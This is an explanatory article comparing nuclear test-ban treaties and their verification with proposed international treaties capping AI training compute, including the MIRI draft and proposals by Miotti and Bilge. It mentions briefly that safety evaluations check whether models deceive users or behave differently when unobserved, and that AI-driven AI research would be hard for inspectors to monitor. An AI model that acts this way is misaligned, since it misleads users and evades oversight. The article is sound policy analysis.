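# An international test-ban treaty for AI: the proposals, their verification and the case against them

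## Nuclear test bans, and how advanced AI is made

An international test-ban treaty for AI is a proposed agreement among states to forbid a step in the development of advanced artificial intelligence that other states can observe. In most of the drafts, that step is a training run above a set size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The idea and the name come from nuclear arms control. From 1963 onward, governments concluded a series of treaties that restricted nuclear explosions but not the weapons themselves, and "test ban" has come to mean a treaty that forbids a step toward a weapon or technology without forbidding its possession. No such treaty for AI exists yet. The proposals rely heavily on the nuclear record, which is longer and more mixed than the name suggests.

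### Why states test, and what a ban takes away

It is hard to be sure from calculations alone that a nuclear weapon will work. In a modern two-stage weapon, a first nuclear explosion, the primary, must supply enough energy to compress and ignite a second stage. If the primary falls somewhat short, the second stage may not ignite. Designers explode devices to find out whether the sequence works, to measure the yield (the energy released) and to gather data for checking their computer models. They need tests most when a state wants a new design, such as a warhead light enough for a particular missile.

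A test ban cannot stop a determined state from building a simple first weapon. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one of that design. A ban also leaves existing stockpiles of tested designs intact. Their owners can keep making copies, and they can maintain ageing warheads with computer simulation, laboratory lasers and subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. But they lose a reliable way to gain confidence in designs that differ greatly from those they have already exploded.

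The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing for the 1996 treaty to take effect, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that a total ban should keep states from refining their existing weapons and designing new kinds. But according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, France, Britain and the United States refused during the negotiations to name limits on weapon development as an objective of the treaty. They were reluctantly willing to accept a preamble that described such limits as a consequence.

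A ban also keeps some countries knowing more than others. The United States has data from about a thousand tests, while China has data from 45. In *Experts*, a report for Defense News, Losey (2025) found agreement among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

### The treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996

The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow in August 1963, and more than a hundred other states have since joined. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) recalls in *30 years later* (2026) that protest against the effects of testing on health and the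 environment had pushed governments towards the ban. The parties could not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would need, so underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. IPPNW adds that all the nuclear-weapon states went on testing underground to develop new weapons. The LTBT therefore did little to slow weapons design, since it moved tests underground more than it stopped them.

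The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) of 1974 instead limited the size of tests. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and it banned underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Smaller underground tests stayed legal, so the two countries could still develop primaries and many complete warheads.

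A ceiling of this kind is harder to check than a complete ban. Observers checking the LTBT only had to establish that an explosion had taken place in a forbidden environment, while those checking the TTBT had to estimate the size of a permitted kind of explosion from seismic waves, whose strength varies with the rock around the device. This uncertainty had political consequences, and Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts by arms-control specialists, describes the TTBT as stuck in the US Senate through the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after joint experiments in 1988 and a new protocol on verification, which is how parties judge whether the others are keeping an agreement.

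The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 drops both the exemption for underground tests and the limit on explosive yield. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the treaty's first article, which forbids parties to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it tests a weapon. The ban therefore also covers so-called peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Parties must also prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under their control and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's.

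The treaty does not cover the possession, production or deployment of nuclear weapons, nor does it cover simulation or subcritical experiments. It does not define "explosion", which leaves some room for argument about whether it bans experiments that release a very small amount of nuclear energy.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters instead took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. It opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day.

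### From a tremor to an inspection

The CTBT has the most elaborate verification system of the three treaties. It begins with the International Monitoring System, a network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification article on the Federation of American Scientists' website, notes that the breadth of coverage is itself meant to deter states from trying to evade the ban. The stations use four technologies. The counts below come from the tables in the CTBTO's annual report.

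| Technology | What the sensors register | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves travelling through the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, noble gases | 80 | 73 |

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect a release of energy and help to locate it. They cannot by themselves prove that a blast was nuclear, since a large chemical explosion also makes waves. Radionuclide stations can prove it by collecting the particles and gases that a nuclear explosion produces. For underground tests the gases matter most, especially xenon, because they may seep out through rock that traps everything else. But detecting xenon proves little on its own, since reactors and medical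 isotope plants also emit it. The organisation has spent years measuring this changing background.

All stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, most of them in near real time. Software groups the signals into probable events, and analysts correct the results and issue a bulletin. Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* obliges the centre to make all its data, raw and processed, available to every party. Governments, not the centre, judge whether anyone has broken the treaty, and they may also use national technical means, which are their own satellites, seismometers and other remote monitoring.

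The treaty encourages a government that sees something concerning to ask the state involved about it first. That state has 48 hours to answer. The government can also put the question through the organisation's Executive Council, which would have 51 member states.

If the government is not satisfied with the answers, or prefers not to wait for them, it can request an on-site inspection, in which an international team visits the site of the suspected explosion. The treaty text that CTBTO publishes requires the request to be based on data from the monitoring network, national technical means or both. The organisation's director-general passes the request to the suspected state within six hours, and that state then has 72 hours to explain itself.

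The Council must then vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, under paragraph 46 of Article IV. Approval requires at least 30 of the 51 members to vote in favour. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against, and an accuser has to win over many countries outside its own alliance.

The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the Council approving the inspection, which then continues unless a majority of the Council's members votes to end it. Drilling, the most intrusive technique, needs a majority in favour. An inspection lasts up to 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more. The inspected state may shield sensitive sites unrelated to the inquiry, but it has to give the team access to the area and, where it restricts entry, make every reasonable effort to show its innocence by other means. A state that abuses the right to request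 inspections can lose it for a time.

### The treaty's status in late 2026

This inspection procedure is not available yet because the CTBT has not entered into force. That will happen 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. The negotiators listed the states that had taken part in the Geneva conference's 1996 session and that the International Atomic Energy Agency recorded as having nuclear power or research reactors. They meant to include every country that could plausibly develop nuclear weapons, but the rule also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

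Nine of the required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. Support outside that group is close to universal. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, which brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

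In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the treaty, well short of the two-thirds majority required. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Senate could still take the treaty up again, but the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian daily Kommersant, attributes Russia's withdrawal of its own ratification in 2023 to that stance, saying Russia wanted the same status as the United States. Russia kept its signature and stayed in the monitoring system. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities and still sends their data to Vienna.

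Although the treaty is not yet in force, its monitoring network already operates provisionally, and the large nuclear powers observe voluntary moratoria on explosions. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have declared tests since 1996, most recently North Korea in 2017. Until the treaty takes effect, inspectors can only rehearse. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, with some 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, based on a fictional suspected test. It is the third exercise on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

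The moratoria have come under strain since late 2025. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* quotes the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov as promising "appropriate and proportional" countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tests. Ulyanov thought it too optimistic to rule out a resumption of testing.

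On 6 February 2026 the United States made a more specific charge. It told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling. Decoupling means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity, so that less of the shock passes into the rock and distant seismometers record a weaker signal. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

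The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has collected the technical replies, which show what the monitoring network can detect. Floyd said on the same day that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT (around 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield) or more, and that it had found nothing consistent with a test on that date. Eleven days later he added that the stations had registered two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, far below that level and too faint for anyone to establish their cause from the network's data alone.

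NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, independently searched the whole day's records. It found one signal, of magnitude 2.5 to 3.0, that might have come from the area of Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. An ordinary underground explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes. A strongly decoupled explosion could have a yield of several hundred tonnes, or more than a kiloton in ideal conditions. A small natural earthquake could also have produced the signal, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

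So the public seismic evidence leaves the question open. The treaty provides for inspections to resolve such doubts, but no state can request one until the nine hold-outs, which include both the accuser and the accused, ratify it. Washington has turned to its own research instead. In October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on an experiment that used conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, so that American monitors could learn to recognise one.

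### How a frontier model is made

The draft AI treaties would restrict training runs, much as nuclear test bans restrict explosions. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights.

Training begins with weights set at random. The developer feeds the network text, broken into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each next token. A program measures how wrong the predictions were and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well and has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning in the process.

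The arithmetic is simple and there is a vast amount of it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of the kind that chips perform. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with OpenAI's own figure. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10²⁵, the number Meta itself published in July 2024.

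No single chip could finish such a calculation in a useful time. Developers link tens of thousands of specialised processors, mostly descendants of graphics chips, in a data centre, which is a building or campus with the power and cooling to run them. "Compute" refers to both this hardware and the work it does.

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can sustain something like 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Twenty thousand of them running for 60 days would do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the Llama model. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same cluster nearly five months, or 48,000 chips 60 days. Developers have both used more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer running times.

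A training run produces the finished model, stored as a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the Llama file takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A nuclear test, by contrast, destroys the device and leaves its makers with knowledge.

The first long training run, often called pre-training, produces a model that continues text fluently but does not yet reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, human ratings of its output, and mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Post-training adjusts the same weights by the same kind of arithmetic. It has traditionally taken far less compute than pre-training, but developers have put growing amounts of compute into it since they began training models to reason at length before answering.

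Using a trained model is called inference. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each token of output, so a single answer requires very little computation compared with the training run. But millions of users add up, and a model that reasons at length uses more computation on every question. Developers can use many of the same chips for training, inference and experiments. Outsiders have to estimate how a company divides them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) sets out to do this for five of the largest developers.

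Few companies still disclose how much compute their largest training runs use, so these figures also have to be estimated. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That threshold is over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3, which was released less than five years earlier. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The European Union's AI Act already places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

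Developers also try out ideas on many smaller models before the final training run, and they do all of this work out of public view. In its comparison of final training runs with total research computing, Epoch AI assumes that a firm uses the compute for a model several months before the public sees it.

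## What an AI test ban would forbid

Under most proposals, each state that joined an AI test-ban treaty would promise not to carry out any training run above a stated amount of compute, and to stop anyone else under its jurisdiction from doing so. The promise resembles the first article of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with a large training run in place of a nuclear explosion. Whether a run broke the treaty would depend on how many FLOP it used, not on how dangerous the finished model was.

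Drafters therefore have to settle what counts as a training run. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods could well kill everyone. The paper counts as training every process that adjusts a model's weights by learning or search, from pre-training to later tuning on specialised material. It excludes techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as writing a better prompt.

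### Four meanings of "test"

An AI test ban would forbid very different things depending on whether "test" means a large training run, research in which AI systems improve AI systems, the release of a finished model, or a safety evaluation of a finished model.

Nearly all the drafts apply the ban to training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most set their threshold in training compute. Much of the appeal is practical, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can look for and which the few companies that make them can refuse to supply. Engineers can also count the operations a run uses. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern, and some researchers want other measures alongside compute. Scher and colleagues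 would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

Research by AI systems on AI is arguably closer to what the drafters fear. Scher and colleagues think that models able to do most of the work of developing their successors might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. But from outside, such research looks like ordinary inference, because an existing model runs on chips and writes code, as it does for any paying customer. Inspectors could much more easily establish that nobody is training a new model than that no existing model is doing forbidden work. In August 2025 the MIRI team judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, and warned that monitoring would get harder the longer capabilities advanced. Such judgements go out of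 date quickly. If AI systems found far more efficient training methods, a training run below the limit could become as dangerous as one above it.

Release is the easiest of the four to observe, since companies announce it, but it comes too late. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own purposes, an army would never release its models, and a thief can copy the weights before any launch. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had openly released many of these, and the team concluded that no treaty could feasibly stop people from using them. If a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which is far more intrusive.

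That leaves safety evaluation, which is what people in the industry usually mean by testing a model. Evaluators try to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching. Forbidding this would defeat the purpose of the treaty. A nuclear test ban works because states have less confidence in warheads they haven't tested. But an AI model works just as well without a safety evaluation, and its owner could still sell it without finding out how dangerous it is. Banning evaluations might slow development a little, because developers also use them to find and fix a model's weaknesses, but that benefit is small compared with the risk of not knowing the dangers.

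The drafts therefore require evaluations. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body demand evaluations of models trained within the limits, use the results to revise those limits, and authorise a training run above them to evaluate safety. Evaluations cannot replace the limits, however. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's results considerably, and that nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might do harm. They quote the British government's AI institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

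### A training run makes the thing itself

The largest difference between the two kinds of ban is that breaking a nuclear test ban gives the violator only knowledge, while breaking a ban on AI training runs gives it a model that it can copy.

Discovering a violation a week later helps much less with a secret AI training run than with a secret nuclear test. A state that has carried out one nuclear test has learned something about a design, but it still has to build the warheads and fit them to missiles, which gives other governments time to respond. A state that has finished a forbidden training run already has the model and can run as many copies as it has chips for.

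An AI ban therefore has to prevent violations before they happen, through advance notice, approval and the ability to interrupt a training run. There may be little time to do so. The cluster of 20,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in several of the drafts, in about 35 hours. Under the CTBT, a state has 48 hours just to answer a question about a suspicious event.

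This makes the proposal more like a ban on producing plutonium than a ban on nuclear explosions. Training does still resemble testing in that it is an experiment, since developers do not know exactly what they will get. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for a cap, which lowers the risk that someone accidentally and irreversibly crosses a dangerous level of capability. Nuclear designers also sometimes misjudged the yield of a device, but the test destroyed the device, whereas a model still exists after training.

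Just as a nuclear test ban leaves existing warheads in place, the MIRI draft would leave existing models in use. Companies could keep running the chatbots they already had, even those trained far above the limit, but could not heavily retrain them.

### What a test ban is not

Several other kinds of agreement restrict dangerous technology, and the AI drafts mix them freely.

A non-proliferation treaty sets different rules for countries that may have a weapon and those that may not, while a test ban applies the same rule to every country. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass their weapons on and the other members promise not to acquire any. The proposal by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches. Its training limit applies equally to the United States, China and small countries such as Tonga,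 but a separate provision creates a presumption against selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

A stockpile cap limits how much a state may own. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. An AI treaty could similarly limit the number of chips each country owns. None of the drafts discussed here sets such a limit, although the MIRI draft would let the treaty's governing council limit how many chips the world produces in a year.

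A safeguards inspectorate lets an activity continue and checks that it stays harmless. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A similar AI inspectorate would monitor large training runs without forbidding them. Most of the drafts allow supervised training below the level they forbid, and readers can easily mistake a proposal to supervise training for a proposal to stop it.

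A pause by one company or country binds only whoever declares it. They can end it when they like, and nobody else has a right to check that they are keeping to it. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that companies coordinate pauses triggered by evaluation results, but that would still be an arrangement among firms. Firms see the limits of pausing alone. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace, and both worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

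### Where the drafts draw the line

Two of the treaty texts that set a fixed ceiling on training are from 2023. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti (2023) offered world leaders a 14-article template called the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Later papers credit it to both Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The treaty would require states to forbid AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold and to regulate those above a much lower Danger Threshold. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

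The other text, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, came slightly earlier and has a different structure. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above a second, higher limit. The table compares both texts with the MIRI draft.

| Draft | Controls begin above | Nobody may train above | Between the two |
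|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Each state regulates its own developers |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may train |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | International inspectors approve each run |

Other proposals have a single threshold at which regulation starts. Robert Trager and colleagues put it at 10²⁴ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI puts it at 10²⁵ FLOP and adds two criteria: the number of weights in the model and whether its developers expect it to surpass GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. PauseAI concedes that the second criterion may be hard to enforce.

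Miotti's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues both use the figure 10²⁴, but they count operations differently. Chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and shorter ones are faster. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert everything to 16-bit operations or take the raw total, whichever is higher. Developers now do most of their training with 16 bits or fewer. Under Miotti's wording, a lawyer could argue that an operation on these shorter numbers counts in full, counts for half or does not count at all.

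The difference in scope matters more. Miotti would have states prohibit the development of systems above the Moratorium Threshold and also their "deployment, transfer, possession and use", by civilians and armed forces alike. That goes well beyond a test ban and is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that outlaws a whole class of weapon. Miotti names that convention as one of the models for the text. If the treaty had applied in mid-2025, governments would have had to withdraw the 50 to 100 models that the MIRI team counted above the threshold, many of them in daily use and some already on private computers.

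Miotti would also have states forbid human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, however little compute they take. Several companies openly pursue these goals, so the ban would affect them immediately, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a legal presumption. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test. They then presume that anyone who trains above the compute limits without permission is trying to build it, so inspectors can rely on the count of training operations and nobody has to prove intent.

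Miotti's text has few provisions for checking compliance. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and then negotiate in good faith to set up an agency that could verify the reports. The obligations would take effect before the agency existed, and it would be created only if the negotiations succeeded. The CTBT, by contrast, includes its monitoring system in the treaty itself.

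The joint laboratory in Bilge's text has no counterpart in nuclear test bans, which never set aside an international site where explosions stayed legal. It could allow research on powerful models, including research on how to control them, to continue without a race. Miotti, with other co-authors, has proposed a similar body called the Multinational AGI Consortium. But a laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable AI would itself be very powerful. Finke notes that it could come to overshadow any single member state, and that creating it would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation. Scher and colleagues would defer the idea. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, and hope that by then people will know how to run one safely.

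### The MIRI agreement, article by article

Scher and colleagues drafted 15 treaty articles, most with a commentary and a list of earlier treaties that contain similar provisions. They describe their figures as best guesses. They also say that a precedent shows that a provision is politically and practically possible, but does not show that it would work for AI.

| Article | Main content | Precedents that the drafters name |
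|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | No state develops superintelligence or permits work that materially advances towards it | NPT; 1995 ban on blinding lasers |
| II. Definitions | Training run, FLOP, thresholds, AI chip | None |
| III. Institutions | A governing council, at first only the United States and China, and a technical body | US–Soviet missile treaties; the IAEA's board |
| IV. Training | The limits on training and post-training | TTBT; LTBT; 1922 Washington Naval Treaty; START |
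| V. Chips | States declare and gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips | Washington Naval Treaty; START; LTBT |
| VI. Chip production | The technical body coordinates the tracking of new chips from the factory on | 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty; export controls |
| VII. Chip use | Inspectors and instruments check what the chips are doing | IAEA cameras; START data-sharing |
| VIII. Research | Limits on work that makes AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify | US nuclear secrecy law; 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering |
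| IX. Checks on research | Interviews, auditors and national agencies | Post-Soviet programme to employ weapons scientists |
| X. Information | Intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention; CTBT |
| XI. Disputes | Deadlines for answering accusations | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII. Protective actions | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force | UN Charter; strikes on Iran's nuclear sites |
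| XIII. Reviews | Evaluation of models trained within the limits | START data-sharing |
| XIV. Revision | Amendment by the council; a conference every three years | NPT; Biological Weapons Convention |
| XV. Duration | No expiry date; a state may withdraw on conditions | Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty |

Article IV contains the test ban itself. By the rule from the previous section (C ≈ 6 × N × D), a developer could train a new model of 100 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens and stay just under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 would have been legal with approval, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used 38 times the limit.

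The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of an existing large model, because so many such models already exist. Under that limit, someone who had downloaded the big Llama model could train it on roughly 41 billion more tokens, about a quarter of one per cent of what Meta used. That is ample for teaching it a company's documents or a medical specialty. The articles contain no rule for adding up several such runs on the same model. This looks like a loophole, but inspectors who had approved one run could refuse the next.

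Every training run between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling needs permission. The developer submits its training code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must be physically present at the facility, and both must approve in writing before training starts. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a halt if the model's behaviour looks worrying. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

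These are small runs by industrial standards. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in around a week. A university in France or India would need the approval of two foreign governments to train a modest language model. Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for work that the technical body considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, including supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Either of the two governments could also veto an exemption.

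The training limits don't require this concentration of authority. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits but has much more conventional institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a conference of all members and to a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states drawn from every region. A proposed training run would be approved automatically if the agency neither responded within 30 days nor asked for more time. The agency would also keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas in the later MIRI text the technical body passes everything to the US and Chinese governments.

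The case for the two-country version is that no agreement can succeed without both governments, each will insist on checking the other for itself, and a council of two can change a threshold faster than a conference of 190. Other governments might not accept it. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to follow the two leading AI powers once they understand the danger, with security guarantees and access to chips as inducements, and sanctions if those fail. The proposal leaves the rest of the council's membership to be negotiated.

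The other articles exist largely because a limit on training would not work alone. Inspectors can count FLOP only if they know where the chips are, which is the reason for Articles V to VII. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the drafters also restrict some research, a step they say is normally a bad idea but necessary here.

### What the drafts take from nuclear test bans

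The texts borrow from nuclear test bans and many other treaties, often relying more on the others. Miotti names the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's treaty as sources. Finke compares how earlier arms-reduction, naval, biological-weapons and environmental treaties end, but includes no test bans.

Scher and colleagues use all three of the nuclear treaties described in the previous section. For Article IV, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as an example of a numerical cap, which avoids long arguments over what a qualitative phrase means. They also see a similar purpose in the two limits. The 150-kiloton limit was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads, and a FLOP limit would hinder the development of more capable models, as long as greater capability continues to come from larger training runs.

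Of the three treaties, the TTBT is the most similar to an AI test ban, since both permit an activity up to a certain size. But the TTBT left the superpowers free to go on developing most of what they wanted, and the MIRI team does not intend to give AI developers that freedom. Its proposed limit is below what developers had already reached in 2025. The precedents for a limit of that kind are the Washington Naval Treaty, which obliged the great powers to scrap dozens of warships, and START, under which each side gave up thousands of warheads. Even these are imperfect precedents, because AI companies could keep running models that exceed the limit, whereas navies had to break up their surplus battleships.

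In the commentary on chips, Scher and colleagues consider registering the largest data centres first and small clusters later, as inspectors become better at finding them. They compare this with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The nuclear powers then moved their testing underground, so the precedent is not encouraging. Scher and colleagues also concede that a gradual approach would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

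The proposals take only a legal formula from the CTBT. It lets each state use its own satellites and sensors to check on the others, and it also appears in several other arms-control treaties. The proposals do not model their institutions on the CTBT's organisation in Vienna, and they take their short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Permission until someone finds danger

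Rebecca Scholefield, Otto Barten and Samuel Martin end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival; Martin is independent. Their treaty would apply from the start to all AI development above a compute threshold, but would allow that development by default. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

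Only the pause in this treaty is conditional. Governments could begin soon, because Britain, the United States, Japan and others had already set up AI safety institutes by early 2025. The treaty would cost developers far less than a flat ban, as long as the auditors found nothing alarming.

Its weak point is the evidence that would trigger a pause. The auditors would rely heavily on evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues say are still an immature science. They also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He suggests working backwards from the evidence that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as companies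 do in other hazardous industries.

The choice matters because the evidence will often be ambiguous. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. The conditional treaty is essentially an inspection system with the power to halt development in an emergency. If it allows development to continue when the evidence is ambiguous, governments could still be arguing over test results while a dangerous model is being developed. A fixed ceiling avoids that argument, but it also stops many training runs that would have done no harm.

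### How long the ban would last

Most of the AI drafts describe a delay, unlike nuclear test bans, which have no intended end and whose negotiators did not expect nuclear explosions to become safe one day. Miotti would let the future agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues expect to wait, possibly for decades, until researchers have a years-long record of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend, and agree that their methods will work on superintelligence.

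Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examines who would decide this and how. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a treaty with a compute limit like MIRI's, and treats ending the ban as raising that limit in steps. A good condition for raising it should track the real level of risk, leave little doubt about whether it has been met, respect national sovereignty and have worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks accuracy in tracking risk first among these criteria and precedent last, and finds no candidate condition that does well on all four.

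A fixed expiry date is clear and has plenty of precedent. But it would not depend on whether AI had become safer, and developers who expected the ban to lapse would spend its last years preparing to scale up quickly. A council of experts might judge the risk better, but governments could dislike letting it decide when the ban ends. The ban could instead end after a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep it in place could cause one. A good record with limited models would also be little evidence that unlimited ones are safe.

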